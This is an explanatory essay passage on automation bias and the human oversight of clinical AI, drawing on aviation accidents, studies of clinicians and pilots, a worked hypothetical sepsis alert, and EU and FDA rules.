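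Comparing people is also difficult, especially on an easy test. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images each screener would need for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. The number rose from 93 at the start of the four years to 189 at the end, as average scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. When a score affects someone's job, experts recommend at least 80% and ideally more than 90%. By the last half-year, reaching 90% would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener had seen. European rules nonetheless require retraining for screeners with low scores.

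A hospital can get a useful figure sooner by pooling its clinicians' results. If 20 radiologists each read 20 different planted cases, their 400 results are enough to estimate how well the department catches the AI's errors, but not to identify the weakest reader.

Planting AI errors to measure how often radiologists catch them introduces a bias that planting more cases will not remove. If an AI misses a cancer in one scan out of 1,000 and a hospital plants such misses in 2% of scans, its radiologists will see them about 20 times as often as they otherwise would. This will probably make them more alert, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in a department that does not plant cases or has stopped doing so.

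### Answering before the machine does

Automation bias needs a different approach, because a person can check carefully and still defer to the machine. One option is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

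The dermatology physicians described earlier had also answered alone first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. Committing to an answer first may reduce deference, but a physician who disagrees with the assistant still doesn't know which answer is right. The more certain benefit is a record of the disagreement, which a hospital can use to find out who was right.

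Checking an AI's work independently takes time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test by hand and comparing the marks, which used up the time the AI was supposed to save, and they mostly disliked the work. They felt better about concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with unusual answers, and tests where too few points would make a student fail. A hospital could likewise limit independent readings to cases where the AI is known to be weak or a mistake would be serious, plus a random sample of the rest to catch unknown weaknesses.

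### Showing how sure the machine is

A pilot cannot judge from an aid's average accuracy whether to believe it in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid based on a neural network on the icing problem that Sarter and Schroeder had studied. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence, updated continually. The pilots who saw its confidence stalled significantly less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

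A display like this is easy to add once the confidence estimate exists, but the estimate has to be good. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a clinician who treats all cases alike catches 25 of those errors. Then suppose the AI marks 100 cases as uncertain, and the clinician catches 80% of the errors among those but relaxes over the other 900 and catches only 10% there.

If the marked cases contain 35 of the 50 errors, the clinician catches about 30 in total, which is more than without the display. If they contain only 20, the clinician catches 19, which is fewer than without it. On these assumptions, the display helps only if the marked cases contain at least 29 of the 50 errors. A hospital can count the errors in the marked cases before it turns the display on.

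### Accountability

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some student volunteers that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable.

What people are held accountable for is likely to matter. A department that counts only how many scans each radiologist reads holds them accountable for speed. Accountability is unfair if the measurement is poor, as a score from 25 planted cases would be, or if the person can't act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

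### Remedies that disappointed

Warning people about automation bias is easy but has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training students about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that people can check wrong advice when they receive it, but get no prompt to check when the system misses a problem.

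In the same study, pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) repeated the comparison with professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Adding a second pilot did not help, and neither did training about the bias or display prompts to verify the automation's output. Crews even reported the same false memories that single pilots had reported after the imaginary engine fire.

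Telling clinicians that a particular system is unreliable may not work either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for ultrasound staff, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after such a warning. Experiencing failures seems to work better than hearing about them, as it did in Bahner and colleagues' simulated plant.

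Explanations have also helped less than hoped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the teams did no better than when people saw only the AI's confidence. Those AI systems are now old, and the results of newer medical studies are more mixed. Written reasoning helped physicians catch errors in radiology cases, but convincing sources misled the dermatologists. Ong and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps a clinician understand how the system is operating, and caution that too much detail can create unwarranted trust.

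### Practice without the machine

Airlines encourage pilots to maintain their skills by flying by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also train in simulators, and Ong and colleagues give the European requirement as 48 hours every three years, or about two working days a year. They propose something similar for doctors, with a minimum number of cases done without AI. They argue that pilots' skill loss is reversible if airlines deal with it actively, but a quota for clinicians is still untested.

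The harm to patients could be modest. In the earlier illustration, doctors find adenomas in 36.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 28.4% without it. If they did one colonoscopy in 20 without AI, they would find adenomas in about four fewer patients per 1,000 than if they used AI every time.

Those cases would provide little information about any one doctor, however. A doctor who does 400 colonoscopies a year would do 20 without AI, and a detection rate based on 20 examinations has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Fifteen such doctors would together do 300 without AI, which would reduce the margin to about five points, barely small enough to detect a decline like the one in Poland.

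If radiologists record their reading of a scan before the AI's answer appears, the hospital can measure their unaided skill while patients still benefit from the AI. This may underestimate their skill if they take less care because they know the AI's answer is coming. A regular test on a fixed set of images avoids that problem, and the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly.

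Ong and colleagues also recommend simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced breaks from AI in departments that use it routinely. Surprise is important, and was largely missing from the airspeed exercise that Air France's pilots had practised before flight 447. But an unannounced break affects real patients, so a hospital would have to choose a time when a delay could do little harm and have extra staff ready.

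### Keeping one bad value from doing harm

Vigilance and skill do not help much when the machine has acted on a false measurement that looks normal to everyone, so some protection has to be built into the machine.

The simplest measure is a plausibility check on each input. A rule against heights below minus six feet would have exposed the altimeter fault on flight 1951. A weight of 154 kilograms is possible, so a limit on single values would not catch it, but a comparison with last week's 70 kilograms would. Such rules are easy to write, but if they are too strict they reject valid readings. If each rule rejects one valid reading in 1,000 and a recommendation depends on 20 readings, the checks will needlessly interrupt about 2% of recommendations.

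Software can check images too. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reports a feasibility study of a system that flagged scans with unusual characteristics. Most of the flagged scans had something that could mislead an AI, such as a badly positioned patient or a medical device in view. The system also kept a running total of small deviations in the AI's outputs, which can reveal a slow drift before any single result looks odd. This didn't require the correct diagnoses, which is useful in a hospital because they may take months to confirm.

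It also tracked how often clinicians agreed with the AI, which Ong and colleagues recommend watching as a sign of overreliance. Agreement rises when the AI improves but also when clinicians stop thinking for themselves, so a change should lead to a review of cases before anyone draws a conclusion. Someone also has to be responsible for this monitoring, because a radiologist looking at one scan cannot see drift. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects one report from the people who watch results over many patients and can have the model retrained.

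A second measurement of a different kind catches plausible errors that these checks miss. It works best on a schedule, because then it doesn't depend on someone suspecting a fault. For example, a single fingerstick test each morning would reveal a persistent fault in a glucose sensor within about a day.

Limiting what an automated system may do reduces the harm from undetected errors. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system in a crosswind stronger than its certified maximum. A designer can cap how much insulin a pump gives in an hour, although a cap low enough to make every sensor error harmless would leave some real cases of high blood sugar untreated. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can build generative AI that stays within such clear limits.

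When two inputs disagree, the machine needs a safe state to fall back on. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off, because a 737 MAX can fly without it. An insulin pump can't simply stop delivering insulin, but it can return to a preset rate and prompt the user for a fingerstick.

Finally, a model can abstain, giving no answer when an input is missing or unlike anything in its training data. This gives clinicians more work, mostly on the hardest cases. The system must also show when the model has abstained, because if it displays only alerts, a patient the model could not assess looks the same as one it rated as safe.

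### When alerts crowd one another out

Nearly all of these protections can produce an alert, and a designer can always find a reason to add another. Alarm fatigue occurs when staff get so many alerts, most of them unimportant, that they respond slowly or stop responding. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day. Of the nearly 13,000 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers reviewed, 89% were false.

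Each extra check tends to be less useful than the one before it, because earlier checks have already found the easiest problems, but it adds its own false alerts. As the share of alerts that matter falls, staff notice and pay less attention to all of them, including the correct ones. This is how staff overlooked a correct warning about the UCSF overdose.

The monitoring system in the FAMOS study triggered few investigations during its trial, which its designers consider an advantage. A hospital can send an alert to one person instead of five, or put a minor problem on a list that someone reads once a shift. If nobody can say what the recipient of an alert should do, the hospital probably doesn't need that alert.

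### A sepsis alert for an invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 ward stays a month, 60 of which involve sepsis. Without AI, its staff recognise sepsis in time in 48 of these patients and late in the other 12. The hospital buys a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record.

The hospital first has to choose how high the risk must be to trigger an alert. The last two columns are guesses about how staff will behave, and the hospital would have to check them.

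| Setting | Sepsis patients flagged | False alerts | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that staff act on promptly | Sepsis patients reviewed promptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 of 60 | 45 | 2.5 | 95% | 28 or 29 |
| Middle | 42 of 60 | 126 | 5.6 | 90% | 38 |
| Loose | 51 of 60 | 459 | 17 | 60% | 31 |

The loose setting flags the most patients with sepsis, but alarm fatigue makes its results worse than the middle setting's, so the hospital chooses the middle one. The model then misses 30% of patients with sepsis. This is a much smaller share than the Epic model missed in Michigan, but 18 patients a month still depend on somebody noticing their sepsis without an alert.

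For their sake, the screen never shows the words "low risk". When nurses take a patient's observations, they record whether they are worried about infection before the model's result appears. With 200 beds, six rounds of observations a day and five seconds for each answer, this takes 100 minutes of nursing time a day across the hospital. What happens next depends on both answers:

| Nurse | Model | Response |
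|---|---|---|
| Worried | Alert | Doctor sees the patient within 30 minutes |
| Worried | No alert | Doctor sees the patient within 30 minutes |
| Not worried | Alert | Nurse repeats the observations at once; doctor sees the patient within an hour |
| Not worried | No alert | Next routine observations |

The top two rows are the same on purpose, so that a nurse never has to defend a concern just because the model has not raised an alert. In the third row, the nurse counts the patient's breaths by hand and a colleague takes blood for a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. Neither check relies on the pulse oximeter, which could have misled both the nurse and the model.

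The model may page a nurse and request the blood test, but it may not start antibiotics. Three in four of its alerts are false, so automatic treatment would give antibiotics to 126 patients a month who do not have sepsis. If a patient's observations are more than eight hours old, or a value fails a plausibility check, the model gives no score. The screen then shows "No score: observations needed", and taking new observations is added to the nurse's list without an alarm. If the whole system fails, every ward screen shows this, and the nurses keep recording whether they are worried. Each ward practises working this way for one day every three months, with an extra doctor on duty.

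The hospital still has to find out whether the staff remain a useful check. It can't safely test them with an imaginary patient on a real ward, but it can track how they do with the 18 real patients the model misses each month. With the middle setting, about four of the 42 flagged patients do not get a prompt review. To have fewer than the 12 late recognitions it had before the AI arrived, the hospital must therefore be late for fewer than eight of the 18, which means staff must recognise sepsis in time in more than about 57% of them. Staff used to recognise 80% of all sepsis patients in time, but these 18 may be harder to recognise, and the staff may have begun to wait for the alert.

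Collecting 100 such patients takes five to six months. If staff recognised 70 of them in time, the margin of 9 points would put the true rate between 61% and 79%, which is good enough. If they recognised 65, the range would extend down to 56%, and the hospital could not yet be sure that the alert was doing more good than harm. To find patients whom both the model and the staff missed, someone has to review the records of everyone who died or went to intensive care, as well as those treated for sepsis. Cases that were never correctly diagnosed will still be missing, so the true rate is probably somewhat lower than the measured one.

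## How far the aviation comparison holds for medicine

Researchers and airlines tried many of these measures on pilots before anyone proposed them for doctors. How well they will work in a hospital depends partly on how closely clinical work resembles flying.

Medicine has copied aviation for decades. Ong and colleagues trace surgical checklists, simulation training and incident reporting without automatic blame to flight safety. Soon after the second 737 MAX crash, the Petrie-Flom Center asked in *A Healthcare Frame for the Boeing Crashes* whether aviation should remain the gold standard.

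### Two versions of the comparison

Mongan and Kohli (2020), radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, thought that medicine should learn from aviation's failures as well. Their commentary draws five lessons from the MAX, which HealthExec's *2 plane crashes, 5 warning points for AI-eager radiology* and Diagnostic Imaging summarise:

| Lesson | On the 737 MAX | In radiology |
|---|---|---|
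| A failing AI system can be worse than no AI | MCAS pushed the nose down | Software that sorts the reading list puts emergencies last |
| Check the inputs and test the whole system, not just the algorithm | MCAS acted on one false reading | A good model receives bad data |
| Tell people the system exists and how it might fail | The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS | AI processes images before the radiologist sees them |
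| A system that acts by itself needs clear alerts and a quick, lasting way to disable it | MCAS came back five seconds after a pilot used the trim switches | Rare in 2020, when most radiology AI only advised |
| Regulation may not be enough | The FAA delegated much of the safety review to Boeing | The FDA was piloting a scheme to certify developers instead of products |

The reading list could be reversed if the AI gives urgent scans high numbers but the hospital's software puts low numbers first. In the earlier queueing example, urgent and non-urgent scans both wait 54 minutes on average without AI. If the AI labels the urgent scans correctly but the list is reversed, urgent scans wait about 3 hours and 13 minutes on average, and the others wait 19 minutes. The average over all scans is still 54 minutes, so a manager who tracked only that figure would miss the problem.

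Both news accounts call MCAS AI, although it was conventional software. The lessons still hold because they are about connecting software to sensors and people. Pilots could disable MCAS with the cutout switches, contrary to what Diagnostic Imaging reports, but this also disabled the electric trim they needed to reverse its effects. The fourth lesson should therefore include a requirement that switching off a faulty system must not also disable something essential.

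Ong and colleagues, who include flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, concentrate on the clinician. They want doctors to treat AI as a "digital copilot" rather than an autopilot, with the clinician as pilot in command. They think a system can safely do much of the work if the clinician still exercises judgement, and that the danger arises when the clinician hands over both.

Their proposals include the unaided practice and simulated AI failures described earlier. They also suggest keeping AI away from trainees until they have basic clinical skills, and agreeing on what every clinician who uses AI should know about it. They borrow another rule from aviation. A pilot who loses track of the automation should reduce it step by step, or disconnect it, until the situation is clear again. An anaesthetist whose equipment adjusts drug doses automatically can do the same.

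Calling the software a "copilot" overstates what it can do. A human copilot holds a licence, can look out of the window and can explain a doubt. A clinical AI system often works from the same record as the doctor and may repeat errors in that record. Ong and colleagues also write that clinical judgement should remain "the ultimate safety redundancy", which is uncomfortably close to the role Boeing gave the MAX's pilots. Mongan and Kohli advise that a system should cross-check its own inputs, a safeguard that does not depend on anyone's vigilance.

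### Fixed runways and varied patients

In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the psychiatrist Lazarus (2026) responds to a doctor who, after an automatic landing in thick fog, wondered how soon medicine would handle its trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus answers that automatic landing works because the runway is fixed, the physics is predictable and engineers have tested the system exhaustively. Hard medical problems, Lazarus argues, are ambiguous and keep changing, and people may disagree about what the treatment should achieve.

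This is a good argument against handing over the hardest cases. It is less convincing against automating narrow, well-defined tasks, which is where developers have tended to start. Automatic landing takes over in the worst conditions, whereas ChestLink reports only the chest X-rays it classifies as normal with the highest confidence. Radiologists already step aside entirely for those X-rays, although Lazarus says there is no moment in medicine when the human should do so.

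Ong and colleagues accept that patients vary far more than aircraft, and call their lessons transferable principles, not a blueprint. This variation matters most when applying evidence from one case to another. Aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, so a fault in one is a warning about the rest. But hospitals can run identical copies of an AI model on very different patients and scanners, so a fault found at one hospital may not occur at another.

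If a breast-screening model misses 2 of 100 cancers at one hospital and 6 of 100 at another, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though each hospital would have to screen about 17,000 women to reach 100 cancers. A model's good record at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform at the next than an aircraft type's record is of how the next aircraft of that type will perform.

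Pilots and clinicians are more alike than their tasks are. Pilots flying in simulated icing conditions, radiologists rating mammograms and physicians consulting ChatGPT all did worse when the automated advice was wrong. Because researchers have tested clinicians directly, the evidence that wrong advice impairs their performance no longer has to rest on an analogy with pilots.

Airlines and hospitals also start from very different levels of safety. Based on 2022 airline figures in an article from MIT's aerospace department, someone who flew every day would be in a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. The article also cites a World Health Organization report that one in ten patients in high-income countries is harmed while receiving hospital care. The first figure counts only fatal accidents and the second counts any harm, but the gap is still enormous. An AI system that caused a disaster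 once in 10,000 uses would ruin aviation's safety record, but in a hospital it might be safer than what it replaced.

### Limits that a pilot can check

The crosswind limit on automatic landing is useful because the pilot can find out the wind speed beforehand from a source outside the landing system, and because engineers have shown that the system works below the limit.

A narrow medical model can have similar limits. A hospital can check a patient's age, the type of scanner and the angle of the image before a mammography model processes it. Such limits are much harder to set for a large language model. The hospital can decide who may use the model and for which tasks, but two permitted requests may get answers of very different quality. In Shin's tests, asking two models for a work-up of a lung nodule led them to omit most of the dangerous findings, and a doctor would have had no gauge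 showing that the request was outside the models' limits.

Ong and colleagues contrast confident errors by language models with older aviation automation, which they say had explicit failure modes and standardised alerts. That fairly describes automatic landing, but not MCAS or the altimeter on flight 1951, which labelled an impossible height "normal". Language models have more in common with the systems behind those accidents than with automatic landing.

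### Failures that nobody sees

Lazarus argues that investigators can usually trace a failure of aviation automation to a known category, such as a sensor error or a gap in training, while failures in medicine have more diffuse causes. This overstates how well aviation failures are understood, since nobody found out why flight 1951's altimeter went wrong or why a data unit on Qantas flight 72 produced spikes in its data.

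A simpler advantage of aviation is that people usually know when something serious has happened. After one A320 pitched down on 30 October 2025, Airbus found a possible cause and warned airlines worldwide in less than a month.

By contrast, suppose an update makes a breast-screening AI miss one extra cancer per 1,000 women, at a service that screens 1,000 women a week. If those cancers take a year to cause symptoms, the service will have missed about 52 before the first one is noticed. Even then, that first cancer will look like one of the interval cancers that occur with or without AI.

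Smaller failures can stay hidden in aviation too. Investigators knew about most of the wrong height readings on flight 1951's aircraft only because it had recorded them. A hospital could similarly record the model's version, input and output and the clinician's decision, then compare these with the patient's eventual diagnosis. Without that comparison, nobody could tell which recorded cases were missed cancers.

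### Who pays for a mistake

Pilots are aboard the aircraft they fly, and all three pilots of flight 1951 died when it crashed, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a tumour is unharmed. A person who bears only part of the loss has less reason to check than the patient would want, as shown in the earlier calculation about checking.

This difference is easy to overstate, because sharing the danger does not prevent lapses of attention. The pilots of flight 1951 had every reason to watch their airspeed and still failed to do so. Sharing the danger may matter more for deliberate decisions, such as how many scans one radiologist should read in a day, but in both fields the managers who make those decisions are rarely at risk themselves.

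In some treatments, the patient is also the operator. Someone with diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump depends on its sensor for their own safety, as a pilot depends on an aircraft's sensors, but doesn't have a pilot's training.

Patients can also help in ways that passengers usually can't, such as by saying that a tablet looks wrong or that a treatment burns. The first person to recognise a Therac-25 overdose was the patient, whom the staff did not believe. Ong and colleagues list patients' autonomy among the differences that may make hospitals harder to run safely, but it also gives medicine this extra source of information.

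Lazarus adds that responsibility is clear when a plane lands itself, but unclear when a doctor follows an AI system that its maker trained on the wrong patients. The contrast is real but smaller than he suggests, since US and Ethiopian investigators never agreed on how much blame the crew of flight 302 deserved.

### What binds an airline and what binds a clinic

Flying was dangerous when it was new. According to MIT AeroAstro, there were 51 fatal accidents in 1929, three years after Congress passed a landmark law on air travel. That is the most in any year on record, and equivalent to about 7,000 a year at today's volume of traffic. In *Taking Off with AI* (2023), Bondi-Kelly, Hartvigsen and colleagues used this history to ask which institutions health care would need for AI.

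| | Airliners | Clinical AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator certifies each type, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe | Medical device law covers many systems, but some decision support is exempt in the US |
| Investigation | Independent bodies such as the NTSB | Bondi-Kelly and colleagues propose an independent auditor for the US |
| Incident reports | Limited immunity for pilots who report unintentional mistakes | Clinicians often fear punishment for reporting |
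| Training | Compulsory simulator hours | The EU will require competent overseers but sets no hours |

Aviation's separation between investigator and regulator is worth copying. The NTSB could criticise the FAA's guidance after the MAX crashes because the board had not written it. An agency that both approves a product and investigates its failures sometimes has to find fault with itself. According to MIT AeroAstro, Congress took decades to separate the two roles.

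Limited immunity would help with mistakes that clinicians know about, but not with the 52 missed cancers, because no clinician would know to report them.

Medicine also lacks a general rule that clinicians must stay able to work without AI. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that the FAA has repeatedly told airlines to preserve manual flying skills and to have pilots check whether automated outputs are reasonable. The paper recommends that surgical training do the same, with periodic tests of what trainees can do unaided.

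### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with automation bias and redundancy in neighbouring articles. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

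Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. As described earlier, teaching students about it did not reduce their omission errors. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company can display a warning on the screen, but it does not decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. The Act does require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

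Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backups or fail-safe plans, but redundancy is optional. A manufacturer could use one model and one source of data and still comply if it showed robustness in some other way. Aviation's single-failure rule does not allow that choice once a failure is classed as catastrophic.

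When an AI system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for a diagnosis.

Neither article applies to clinical AI yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, and HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists medical devices among those products. Systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system already on the market by then must comply only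 if its maker substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The same regulation softened a duty relevant to Ong and colleagues' call for minimum competence. Organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate, but must take measures to support the development of that literacy.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which can cause AI inside a larger product to be classed as high-risk. The definition now gives more weight to the developer's stated purpose and excludes software meant solely for convenience or efficiency. According to Orrick, a system whose failure would endanger people's health still qualifies. That exception matters because a company might sell software for sorting scans as an efficiency tool, and the reversed reading list shows how such software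 could harm a patient with a brain haemorrhage.

### The FDA's guidance

In 2016, the US Congress decided that some software for advising clinicians is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as test results, support a professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

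The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but its pairs of examples show where the agency draws the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart trouble | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image |
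| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

Automation bias explains the two pairs in which urgency makes the difference. The FDA says this bias increases when someone has to act quickly, because there is too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras, confirm in their 2026 presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that an alarm for sepsis or stroke remains a device. The sepsis alert in the invented hospital would also be a device.

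Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA supports this with a single source, a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The American rule borrows directly from aviation here. Cooley is right that the citation is thin and old, but the agency could have cited newer experiments, which leave little doubt that clinicians follow wrong advice.

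Those experiments raise a more serious problem for the other half of the FDA's reasoning, that clinicians with enough time can review a recommendation independently. Clinicians who have time for a proper review may still miss the error. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and errors in ChatGPT's advice still lowered their scores. The dermatology physicians reviewed the assistant's sources, and its wrong answers still misled some of them.

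The exemption resembles Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, because a software company can avoid FDA review partly on the grounds that a clinician can check the advice. An error in exempt software usually does less harm, since the FDA still reviews software for urgent uses and image analysis. But in its guidance the FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, and does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

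The 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer more than one option, which gave clinicians a reason to weigh them. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA also intends to let software give a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This avoids padding a list with bad options, but a clinician can accept a single recommendation without comparing it with anything.

### What to copy and what to leave

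The lessons about machinery need the least adaptation. A wrong input that looks normal causes errors in a dosing program as easily as in an autothrottle, so cross-checking inputs, testing the connected system and planning for failures worse than a blank screen all apply unchanged. The rule against counting a person as a reliable backup without measuring how often they catch the machine's errors also applies. Investigators who are independent of the regulator would be as useful in medicine as in aviation.

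Other aviation practices need adapting because patients vary and failures stay hidden. An aircraft's certificate covers every aircraft of that type, but a hospital should also test an AI model on its own patients and repeat the test after updates. Besides collecting incident reports, hospitals need to look for missed diagnoses, for example by following up a random sample of patients whom the AI rated as healthy. Simulator training needs many different cases, because a clinician who rehearses one failure repeatedly may learn only that case. Fixed limits of use suit narrow models. For a language model, a hospital can restrict the task and the wording of requests, but it still needs to check samples of the answers.

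Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours does not transfer to clinical AI. Engineers cannot calculate such a figure for a neural network, because it has no parts with known failure rates. The target would also be wrong for many clinical uses, because it would exclude systems that are far from perfect but safer than current care. Automatic landing is a poor model for difficult diagnoses too, at least until someone can identify in advance the patients for whom clinicians should rely on AI, as pilots can identify the fog that calls for an automatic landing.
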